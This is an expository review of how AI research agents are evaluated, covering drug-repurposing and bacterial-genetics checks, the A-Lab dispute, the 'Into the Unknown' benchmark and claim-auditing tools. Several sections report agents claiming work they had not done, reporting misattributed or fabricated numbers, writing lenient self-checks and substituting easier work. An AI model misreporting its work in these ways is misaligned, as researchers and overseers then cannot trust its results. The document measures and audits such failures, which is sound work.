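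In the first, scientists asked the system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and for doses to test. They reviewed the suggestions and chose which to try. Some of the chosen drugs inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory at concentrations that doctors could realistically use. But some of the suggestions, including pacritinib, already had preclinical evidence behind them. Pacritinib blocks a protein called FLT3, and the cell line named in the request, MOLM13, has a mutation in the FLT3 gene, so a pharmacologist would have expected the drug to work. Gottweis and colleagues also report successes among drugs that nobody had linked to the disease, which are better evidence of the system's judgement.

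The second check concerned liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. The co-scientist proposed three targets that affect how cells switch genes on and off. Drugs aimed at these targets reduced scarring in organoids, which are small clumps of human liver tissue grown in a dish. The experiment had sensible controls, including untreated organoids and a known fibrosis inhibitor, but these can't show whether the idea was new. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* in March 2025 that the drugs were already well established as treatments for fibrosis in laboratory work.

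*Robin: A Multi-Agent System for Automating Scientific Discovery* (2025), by Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, describes a system from the non-profit FutureHouse that used the results of its first predictions to make new ones. Robin searched the literature on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. It suggested drugs that might do this, and people tested them on cells. One compound, Y-27632, increased the clearing activity compared with control cells. Robin analysed the data, proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity and suggested more drugs, including ripasudil, an eye drug already used for glaucoma. Ripasudil also increased the clearing activity.

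Y-27632 and ripasudil both block the enzyme ROCK. After the first result, a pharmacologist might well have picked another ROCK inhibitor, so the fair baseline for Robin's second round is an expert who has seen the data from the first. The experiment also measured only cells in a dish, so it gave no evidence about whether ripasudil preserves patients' sight.

### The bacterial-genetics hypothesis

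The co-scientist's third check resembled CASP more closely, because the answer existed but nobody had published it. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria by packing themselves into virus-like shells. They had spent about ten years working out how the same cf-PICIs could turn up in many bacterial species. Before publishing their answer, which experiments supported, they put the question to the co-scientist. In two days it proposed the same explanation, that cf-PICIs attach themselves to tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter, so using tails from different phages lets cf-PICIs enter different species.

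*New Scientist* then pointed out that much of the idea was already in print. In 2023 Penadés and colleagues had published a paper showing that cf-PICIs make their own shells and take their tails from phages. The remaining step was to realise that the tails could come from phages of different species. Penadés agreed that everything had been published "but in different bits", and said the system had put the pieces together.

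Both sides can be right, because joining published facts into an explanation that nobody had written down counts as novel under the earlier definition, but the step was much smaller than "ten years of work in two days" suggests. Much of that decade went into experiments that the co-scientist didn't have to do. The researchers also knew the answer when they wrote the question, and a well-aimed question can make a problem much easier. A single success can't establish a hit rate. Many laboratories would have to submit questions before publishing their results, as they submit sequences to CASP, to measure one.

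### Anthropic's search for new enzyme systems

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had discovered a previously unknown molecular system in phages. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report the discovery in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) writes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, with no human input, the agents recovered about 200,000 groups of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

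One report described a system the team now calls ART, which consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. An agent noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA, counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce distinct short RNA molecules. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests that they have a function. But the team has not shown that the reverse transcriptase is active, and nobody knows what ART does.

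This is an incomplete prospective test because no experiment has yet tested a prediction about ART's function. Anyone can confirm in the database that the repeats exist, and the RNA measurements support the agent's claim that they matter. The agents could now predict, for instance, how deleting the repeats would affect an infection, before a laboratory tries it. Calculating a hit rate would also require results for all 19 reports, and the announcement covers only one.

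Biologists also raised two objections to the word "discovery", neither of which affects whether the repeats are real. Some argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the real work is finding out what it does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his unpublished doctoral research described essentially the same finding. He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he doesn't allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, but suspects that the search involved more human direction and prior knowledge than the word "autonomous" implies. Anthropic denies having learned from his conversations (*Media Monitor*, 2026). Outsiders can't settle the matter while his research is unpublished, and no literature search, by a person or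 an agent, could have found it.

### The A-Lab dispute

Experimental results still have to be interpreted, and the most fiercely disputed case is the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., *Nature*, 2023) describes an attempt to make 58 materials that calculations predicted to be stable and that the researchers believed nobody had made. Software trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and temperatures, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products. The researchers claimed that the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 materials (71%) in 17 days.

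The identification relied on X-ray diffraction. Crystals scatter X-rays into a pattern of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. Rietveld refinement starts from a proposed structure, calculates the pattern it would produce, and adjusts the structure until the calculated and measured patterns agree as closely as possible. The A-Lab automated this step. A wrong structure may also fit fairly well and be accepted, especially if nobody tries the alternatives.

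In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues, including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton, went through the patterns product by product. Some of the fits were too poor to identify anything. A more common problem, affecting about two thirds of the products, was disorder. The calculations had assumed that each metal occupied its own positions in the crystal, but in real materials similar metals often share positions at random, and the result is frequently a mixture that chemists already know. An ordered crystal would usually produce extra peaks, and the critics found no convincing evidence of order in the data.

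The criticism concerned both accuracy and novelty. The A-Lab had misidentified many products that were more likely to be known materials. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the work had discovered no new materials.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, stood by the work. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement of the data, but replied that the paper's purpose was to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a fair defence of the robotics, since the A-Lab did choose, run and revise recipes without help. But it doesn't justify the figure of 41 new materials, because a material counts towards that total only if the diffraction data can distinguish it from the known alternatives. The A-Lab's own software made that judgement, whereas in CASP independent assessors would have made it before anyone announced a score.

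### Cost, delay and human selection

A program can check a proof or a piece of code at almost no cost, so an agent can try thousands of candidates. But Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The delay also makes it harder to judge current agents. ART took less than a day to find, but working out its function may take years, and the models that found it will be obsolete by then.

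Laboratory tests are expensive, so someone has to choose which predictions to test. Scientists chose which of the co-scientist's leukaemia drugs to test, and specialised software helped choose among OpenAI's proteins. The hit rate therefore depends on both the agent and the selector. A skilled selector can raise it by removing poor suggestions from a mediocre list. If a bad selector rejects the agent's best idea, nobody learns whether it would have worked. Evaluators could separate the two effects by testing the agent's own top choices without a human veto, alongside some of the candidates that experts rejected.

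That takes more experiments, and fair comparisons already need many. In the example of the 1,000 compounds, the agent's rate was 30% and the experts' was 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a laboratory would have to test about 1,250 candidates from each side. Anthropic's entire protein campaign tested 1,320 candidates across 15 targets.

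## Open research questions graded against expert standards

A laboratory can settle whether a designed protein binds its target, but many research questions can't be settled by one measurement. If a physicist asks how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, a good answer is a whole study, and there is no answer key to grade it against. Experts can instead write down what a convincing study would need before the agent starts, so that a grader can check each requirement. Or researchers who have answered the question but not yet published their work can review the agent's paper.

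### Conditions written in advance

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 15 open problems with written requirements. Ten recruited scientists, most of them current or former staff of US Department of Energy national laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. A follow-up qualified if the scientist knew of no published version, thought it would merit publication if done well, and believed an agent could do it entirely in code. About half the problems are exploratory, such as finding where a theory stops working. For these, the agent has no score to improve and must first decide which experiment would answer the question.

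One problem concerns SNAP, a method for predicting the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. SNAP uses a hand-designed numerical description of each atom's surroundings, and the scientist wanted to replace that description with one learned from data. The new method had to be at least as accurate as SNAP on tantalum. The agent also had to test it on at least one other metal and show how accuracy changed with the amount of training data, using ten random samples at each size.

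The scientists described their ideas in two or three sentences and listed any constraints. Claude Opus 5 expanded these into a full task description and a rubric, and the scientists corrected both line by line, making 112 edits. In the SNAP problem, the scientist added a rule that the old and new methods must train on exactly the same data, and deleted a requirement to measure running speed.

Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a task description that stated every condition in the rubric, so it did not have to guess the grading criteria. Agents could search the web, because there was no published answer to find. They had no time limit, and for six problems they had eight high-end GPUs. If an agent stopped before it considered its submission complete, the researchers restarted it, up to five times.

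### Three gates

A submission consists of a paper, the code behind it and the logs from running that code. It has to pass three gates:

1. **Integrity.** The agent has not invented results or made claims that nobody can verify. Every number in the paper, for example, must trace back to a log.
2. **Completeness.** The submission includes all the required files and records.
3. **Sufficiency.** The work meets the success conditions that the scientist set.

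Each gate has its own list of criteria. For gate k, the pass fraction is:

pₖ = criteria passed at gate k ÷ all criteria at gate k

A submission is valid (V = 1) only if it passes every criterion at every gate:

V = 1 if p₁ = p₂ = p₃ = 1, and V = 0 otherwise

An agent's main score is the share of its 15 submissions that are valid (the average of V). Lee and colleagues also report a looser version, in which a submission passes a gate if pₖ is at least 0.9.

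The AI judge is GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex harness. It grades each submission four times, and a criterion counts as passed only if the submission passes it at least three times.

### None of the 135 submissions was valid

Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. None of their 135 submissions was valid, and 114 failed at the integrity gate:

| Model | Integrity criteria passed | Other criteria passed | Papers through the integrity gate | Papers through the completeness gate |
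|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

No paper passed the sufficiency gate. The one complete submission, from GPT-6 Astra, passed the integrity gate but did not meet the scientist's success conditions.

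The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which occurred in 90 submissions. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. These counts don't measure how severe each failure was. A paper with one wrong number can fail the same criterion as a paper with twenty, and only a number-by-number check would tell them apart.

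Inadequate files or records were even more common. The judge found them in 128 submissions, for instance because the agent had not saved a time-stamped plan before running its experiments. The judge also found that 120 submissions had departed from the required methods and 83 had missed the scientific targets.

### How the agents fell short

Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 runs to see what went wrong. In 58, the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program for launching experiments included only one. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had run. That program took its list of experiments from the launcher instead of the plan, so it reported 41 of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

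In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol did this on the SNAP problem. Its method beat SNAP on one division of the data but did worse than SNAP when trained on all of it, and it also did worse on all three other metals. After many attempts at improvement, the agent acknowledged these results and wrote the paper around them. An honest negative result can be good science, but the agent had no deadline and stopped without trying a fundamentally different method.

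In 21 runs, the agent replaced the required work with something smaller or easier. The 64 runs came from a pool of 105, before the study grew to 135 submissions, so these counts may under-represent the newest agents.

Running for longer did not seem to help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took a median of 19.5 hours per problem and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.9 hours, yet Sol passed far more criteria, though that mostly reflects differences between the models. Within a single agent's 15 runs, there was also no clear link between time spent and criteria passed, but harder problems may have taken longer, which could hide a benefit from the extra time.

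### How severe an all-or-nothing gate is

If an agent passes each of n criteria independently with probability q, its chance of passing all of them is qⁿ. GPT-6 Astra passed 97.8% of the integrity criteria. At that rate, its chance of passing every criterion in a set of 40 would be 0.978⁴⁰, or about 41%. At 83.6%, its pass rate on the other criteria, the chance would be below 0.1%, so a score of zero out of 15 is unsurprising.

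The figure of forty criteria is only an illustration, and real criteria aren't independent. One bad decision can make a paper fail several at once, which concentrates the failures in fewer papers. GPT-6 Astra got 73% of its papers through the integrity gate, the rate we would expect if there were about 14 independent criteria.

Mistakes by the judge make the gate even harder to pass. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of criteria, a perfect paper would have only a 67% chance of passing all 40 criteria. Lee and colleagues tested two possible judges by having each grade the same 52 submissions four times. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same rating all four times on 93% of integrity criteria, compared with 88% for GPT-6 Astra. But Opus's verdict on the whole integrity gate was stable for only 69% of submissions, compared with 86.5% for Astra, apparently because Opus's few inconsistencies tended to be on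 criteria that decided whether a paper passed.

A zero could therefore mean that the agents are weak or that the strict rule is too hard for almost any paper to pass. The looser 90% threshold helps distinguish these explanations. Six of the nine agents still get no papers through the integrity gate, so the strict rule doesn't explain their zeros. Across all nine agents, at most eight of the 135 submissions could clear all three gates at 90%. The strict rule matters much more for GPT-6 Astra. At 90%, the number of its papers that pass rises from 11 to 13 for integrity, from one to eight for completeness, and from none to four for sufficiency.

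The strict zero also covers different kinds of failure. Of the submissions, 83 missed the scientific targets, and the other 52 failed for other reasons, such as a thin analysis, the wrong protocol or missing records. It is unclear whether a good human paper would pass, because nobody had pursued these ideas before and there was no human follow-up to grade. Some criteria may also be stricter than the scientists needed. A model drafted them, and a scientist may have left in a requirement that seemed harmless without considering it essential.

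The scientists' opinions support the AI judge's verdicts on the older models. They read papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without knowing which model had written each one, and the judge agreed with all 41 of their judgements about whether a paper had met its goal. This evidence is limited, because if nearly all of those judgements were negative, a judge that failed every paper would have agreed with nearly all of them too. The check also included no papers by GPT-6 Astra, which was both the best agent and the judge, so it couldn't have revealed a bias in the judge towards its own papers.

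Agreement was lower on broader questions, and a paper could pass all three gates without being very good. When the scientists compared the agents' papers with their own for quality and impact, the rubric covered 75% of their criticisms, and the judge agreed with 64% of those. The scientist who reviewed the SNAP follow-ups complained that one paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method, but the judge had rated the same discussion as substantive.

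### What partial scores add

Agents that all score zero can still differ in the share of criteria they pass. The nine agents passed between 44% and 84% of the criteria for completeness and sufficiency.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) reports partial scores as its main result. Its 20 tasks recreate real decisions from drug discovery and genomics. The agent sees a laboratory's records up to a certain point and must decide what to do next. A grader then applies 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. On average, GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash met 18.4%. If agents got credit only for tasks where they met every criterion, all three would probably have scored close to zero.

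Reilly and colleagues found an important weakness that these averages don't show: agents were good at interpreting past experiments but rarely chose the right next one. It seems sensible to keep the all-or-nothing rule for integrity, because one invented result can make a whole paper unusable, and to report partial scores for everything else.

All-or-nothing scores are more informative when the tasks are narrower. Terminal-Bench-Science contains 70 workflows that the contributing scientists had already run themselves, so programs can test an agent's output against a known solution. Each task is marked solved or unsolved. Claude Opus 5 had the best result in the first release, solving 30% of the tasks, but it produced no valid papers in *Into the Unknown*.

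### Shadow evaluations

A rubric written in advance can't cover everything an agent might do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (July 2026), Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues relied on expert reviewers instead. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the papers' original authors to review the results like conference submissions. In this method, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the question. Blind peer review has these advantages to a lesser degree. Its verdicts are also noisy, and a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

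The first question was whether a language model's persona breaks down into separate traits that researchers can control by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build a detector that warns users when new data have made a certain kind of prediction model less accurate, but not when changes in the data are harmless.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. For each question it had $3,000 in model credits, further credits for GPUs, web access, and five days, which the researchers extended to six. They also fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no help with the research itself.

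The original authors rejected both papers. The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the detector paper scored 1, the lowest possible score. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the persona paper, criticised its hand-picked traits and called its prose "dense and heavily hedged". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the detector paper's agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

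The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed problems with rented GPUs on their own. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors, which didn't happen. The logs showed five other kinds of failure:

- **Poor judgement about what is publishable.** The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
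- **Uncreative responses to criticism.** AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
- **Too little backtracking.** The detector agent discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours. It then settled on a negative result and never looked for a seventh approach, although it had 110 hours left.
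- **Poor use of resources.** Both runs ended with more than half of the model credits unspent.
- **Forgotten instructions.** Both papers broke the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review.

Poor backtracking is the best supported of these, because Lee and colleagues found it too, with other problems, harnesses and graders.

The studies' findings on honesty differ. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation in the final papers. In *Into the Unknown*, the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed the integrity gate on all 15 papers, and in nine of them it claimed to have completed work it had not done. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since the lead agent in the shadow evaluations was told to double-check its subagents' work. The studies also used different checks. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and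 code for signs that the agent was hiding or misrepresenting something, while the judge in *Into the Unknown* could fail a paper for a mismatch with its code, whatever the cause.

### A second agent

OpenClaw was an obvious possible cause. The bug had forced it to reset the agent 14 times during the detector run and five times during the persona run, and the agent lost some of its working context each time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex, OpenAI's harness for its own models.

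The new agent used a real dataset in which the data had changed naturally, an improvement on the mostly artificial changes in the first run. But its experiments were still too small, and it made no novel contribution. It also managed its budget badly, in the opposite way to the first run. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper and nearly 100 hours unused. Because the new agent also failed, it is unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures, though both harnesses may have held the models back.

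### Reviewers who already have an answer

The reviewers were co-authors of the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa, one of the reviewers, complained in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though Africa would have left this out of a formal review. A reviewer might mark down a different but equally good approach for the same reason.

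Kirgis and colleagues accept that the lack of blinding is a weakness, but argue that the papers were unambiguously poor. They published the reviews so that other experts could judge for themselves. They also released the persona agent's paper and logs, but withheld those for the detector question because the original study was still unpublished. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the detector verdict, which was the harsher of the two.

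The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, even though they had no answer of their own to defend. This is somewhat reassuring, but the agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft it saw, so it is unclear whether it would have accepted a good one. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts.

The reviewers' main criticisms, such as that a few failed attempts don't prove a method is impossible, don't depend much on personal taste. Bias probably didn't lower acceptable papers to scores of 1 and 2, but it could easily decide the outcome for a better paper. Mixing unlabeled agent and human papers would reduce the bias, although the reviewers would still have their own answers in mind.

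The researchers' expectations could also have influenced the study. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They call their findings tentative and want future teams to include "adversarial collaborators", people who expect a different result.

### What two papers can show

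Two rejections are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. Even an agent that wrote acceptable papers 78% of the time would have two out of two rejected about 5% of the time. Before the experiment, the median forecast among 12 collaborators was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. If that forecast was right, both papers would be rejected about half the time, so the result hardly tests it. The 15 problems in *Into the Unknown* set a tighter limit, but an agent with an 18% chance of producing a valid paper on each would still score zero about 5% of the time.

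Kirgis and colleagues reply that detailed review takes experts days, and that they see shadow evaluations as a complement to larger tests. Their study gives stronger evidence of how the agents failed than of how often they failed. The team spent more than 100 hours reading the logs, and similar problems appeared in all five runs, including two early trials.

The models tested are a more pressing limitation. Anthropic had restricted Claude Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. The team planned to study more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but had apparently published no results by early December 2026. Newer models may do better. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 80% of the criteria for completeness and sufficiency, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Astra passed 84%, compared with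 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

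## Checking whether reported claims match the work done

Most papers in *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity gate, but a verdict on a whole paper doesn't show which numbers are wrong, or whether the agent invented them or took them from the wrong file. To find out, someone has to look for the evidence behind each claim.

### Tracing a claim to its source

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, sort the claims in a research paper into four types, which need different kinds of evidence:

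| Type of claim | Example | What an auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | "Smith showed that smaller networks train faster" | The cited paper exists and supports the statement |
| Numerical | "The method scored 87.3%" | A log or result file that records this score |
| Methodological | "We used a three-layer network" | The code that builds the network |
| Conclusion | "The method beats the baseline by 5%" | Supported claims from which the conclusion follows |

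A Google Cloud team audited 75 papers by five research agents, including its own, ScientistOne. In papers by DeepScientist, 42 of 201 references did not exist. The described method matched the code in 3 of 15 papers by AutoResearchClaw, compared with 14 of 15 by ScientistOne. In the one ScientistOne failure, the paper described a search guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. The comparison may favour ScientistOne, because its makers designed the audit and had to adapt the other agents to unfamiliar tasks.

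Checking a report's claims requires reading the code as well as running it. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, a system that audits agent-written reports. For each claim, ReAgent records the dataset, metric, settings and reported value, finds the relevant code, and runs it. The researchers also checked 96 code repositories by hand. The code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 of them, but in eight of those it did not match the claims. One report, for example, credited an improvement to a technique that the code did not use.

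ReAgent's reading stage caught seven of those eight. Its published accuracy rates imply that it flagged 39 repositories, but 16 of them had no such mismatch.

ReAgent also separates claims that the evidence contradicts from claims it can't test. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but the audit could reach only 30.66 because of a broken download. A file that should have held a trained model contained a web page. ReAgent marked the claim "blocked" instead of "mismatched".

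### Three different faults

An unsupported claim can have one of three faults:

- No run produced the number.
- The number is real but belongs to a different experiment. Meng and colleagues found a paper by The AI Scientist-v2 that reported a score of 25.39, although the program it submitted scored 22.79. The higher score came from an ablation, a run in which the agent changes or removes one component to see what difference it makes.
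- The number is correct but the interpretation is unsupported. A DeepScientist paper treated higher costs as better, so a cost of 1035.1, the worst result, looked like the best.

Different reporting errors need different remedies. If a reported number didn't come from any run, someone has to do the experiment. A misattributed number may need only a correction, though the correct value may undermine the paper's conclusion. An interpretation can still be unsupported even after an auditor has traced every number to its source.

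Much of the concern about invented results goes back to *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases. That figure represents eight of ten tasks attempted by Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. When an experiment crashed, the agent tended to generate synthetic data and report results from it, even when told not to fabricate anything.

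An AI judge with access to the code and logs found more of these cases than human reviewers. The reviewers mostly relied on the paper, so they could catch only implausible numbers, such as a score of 0.65 for random guessing when it should have been close to 0.5. The 80% figure is now mainly of historical interest. It was also imprecise because it came from only ten tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%.

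### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, asked which fault was most common in *Into the Unknown*. They reanalysed all 540 judgments that the benchmark had released, of which 450 were integrity failures. After combining the four judgments on each submission, they had 2,376 verdicts on individual integrity criteria, of which 469 were failures:

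| Criterion | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| The paper matches the code | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| The work follows the method stated beforehand | 27% |
| Claims about what the agent ran are true | 26% |
| The code computes its results instead of containing them ready-made | 1% |
| The agent did not use outside code | 1% |

The agents had usually done something close to what they described. A typical paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten repeated runs when there had been nine.

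The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the other 211, 158 were traceable, 47 were misattributed (they appeared in the agent's files only as some other quantity), and six did not appear at all. The sample deliberately included extra claims that an automatic checker had approved. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed. Their weighted figures also imply that roughly a quarter to a third of the numerical results in these papers were unsupported.

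One paper reported a fidelity (a measure of accuracy) of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the baseline's figure. Another presented a standard deviation as an error. A third reported an overhead of 1.57 times, but the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds.

As the timing example shows, an invented number can match something in the files by chance, which weakens the four-in-five estimate. When the researchers altered reported numbers slightly to make them false, 88% of the false values also occurred somewhere in the files, so an invented number would usually have been classed as "wrong source" too. The kind of match is stronger evidence for misattribution. Most matches were with related quantities, such as the baseline's score or a single run's result, and only a few were with unrelated lines. Misattribution is probably the most common fault in these papers, but its true share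 could be lower than 81%.

### Why searching for the number fails

An obvious automatic check searches the agent's result files for each reported number and accepts the number if it appears anywhere. In the two labelled samples, this check accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, nearly all of which were misattributed. A misattributed number is in the files by definition, so finding it there does not show whether the paper describes it correctly. In one submission, the value 0.1000 appeared 24 times. The paper presented it as an experimental result, but the entry that best fitted the paper's sentence was a configuration setting.

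Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the label attached to it in the files. It uses fixed rules instead of a language model:

1. It extracts each decimal, percentage or number in scientific notation from the paper, along with the surrounding 160 characters. For a number in a table, it takes the row label, column heading and caption.
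2. It finds entries in the result files and logs that round to the same number. It ignores the agent's code, notes and paper, since a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it. It also ignores large blocks of raw data.
3. It scores each matching entry by how many words the entry's label and file name share with the claim's context.
4. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false values made by moving the number up or down by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in its last decimal place.
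5. It certifies the claim if the best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score.

If C is the set of words around the claim and E is the set of words in the entry's label and file name, the score is:

score = (words in both C and E) ÷ √(words in C or E × words in C)

Suppose a paper says, "The graph model predicts alloy hardness on unseen compositions with a mean error of 0.137." Without words such as "the" and "of", the sentence has nine words: graph, model, predicts, alloy, hardness, unseen, compositions, mean and error. Here are three entries that might contain 0.137 ("std" means standard deviation):

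| Label of the entry containing 0.137 | Shared words | Words in either | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| graph hardness mean error | 4 | 9 | 4 ÷ √(9 × 9) = 0.44 |
| graph hardness error std | 3 | 10 | 3 ÷ √(10 × 9) = 0.32 |
| baseline forest density train fold ablation error std | 1 | 16 | 1 ÷ √(16 × 9) = 0.08 |

A simple search would accept the claim in all three cases. If the only match is the baseline entry, the checker does not certify the claim because 0.08 is below the threshold.

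If the match is "graph hardness mean error", the claim is true, and the checker then tests the decoys, from 0.127 to 0.147. Usually none will fit the sentence as well. But if another run of the same model had an error of 0.141 and the same label, the decoy 0.141 would also score 0.44, and the checker would not certify the claim even though it is true.

If the only match is "graph hardness error std", the paper has reported a standard deviation as a mean. The checker would wrongly certify this claim unless a decoy scored at least as well. It checks only entries that contain the reported number or a decoy, so it would miss a correctly labelled mean error of 0.164 elsewhere in the files.

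### What a missing certificate means

The researchers fixed the checker's main settings before labelling any claims. The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. Comparing context separated traceable numbers from misattributed ones. The decoy test did not improve precision on the labelled claims, but it cut the share of deliberately false numbers that passed the check from 18.9% to 1.3%, which would matter if an agent invented results.

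This precision comes with low coverage. The checker certified only 23% of results (after correction for the sampling) and about a third of the traceable ones. Most of the numbers it didn't certify were traceable (57% in papers set aside for the final test and 72% in the earlier sample), so treating "not verified" as "false" would be wrong more often than right. The checker often missed true claims because a sentence listed several numbers or the files contained many similar results with similar labels. It also skips whole numbers, so it couldn't have caught the false claims about 400 rounds of training or ten runs.

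Given the same evidence, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 accepted more of the traceable results than the checker did (95%), but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with the checker's seven. In a test on 129 results, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. A sensible procedure is to accept what the checker certifies, then use a language model to sort the rest for human review.

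Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 of the benchmark's submissions. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% of the numbers from each of the other seven agents. The gap probably exaggerates the difference in traceability. The checker finds about a third of traceable numbers overall, so it would be unlikely to certify 76% of Astra's unless Astra's files were unusually easy to match. Astra's figure also comes from only four submissions.

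Agents could make auditing easier by recording the source of each number as they write. ScientistOne tags each sentence containing a number with a pointer to a line in its experiment log. In Meng and colleagues' test, 627 of 639 numbers matched their tagged lines to within 5%, and most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as one triggered by a graphics card's memory size. But this test compares only the numbers, so a tag that points to the wrong experiment can pass if the value there matches.

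### A second judge

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested how much the benchmark's integrity verdicts depended on its judge, GPT-6 Astra, by having Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and rubric. Claude passed 12 at the integrity gate, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two agreed on 22 of the 30. Each judge was highly consistent when it regraded the same paper, so random variation can't explain most of the disagreement.

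Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, more in those by Anthropic's and the most in those by open-weight models. Opus was especially lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with so few papers this could be chance. Nobody resolved the judges' disagreements by hand, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate. The benchmark's count of 21 passes out of 135 could have been quite different with another judge, even if the ranking had stayed much the same.

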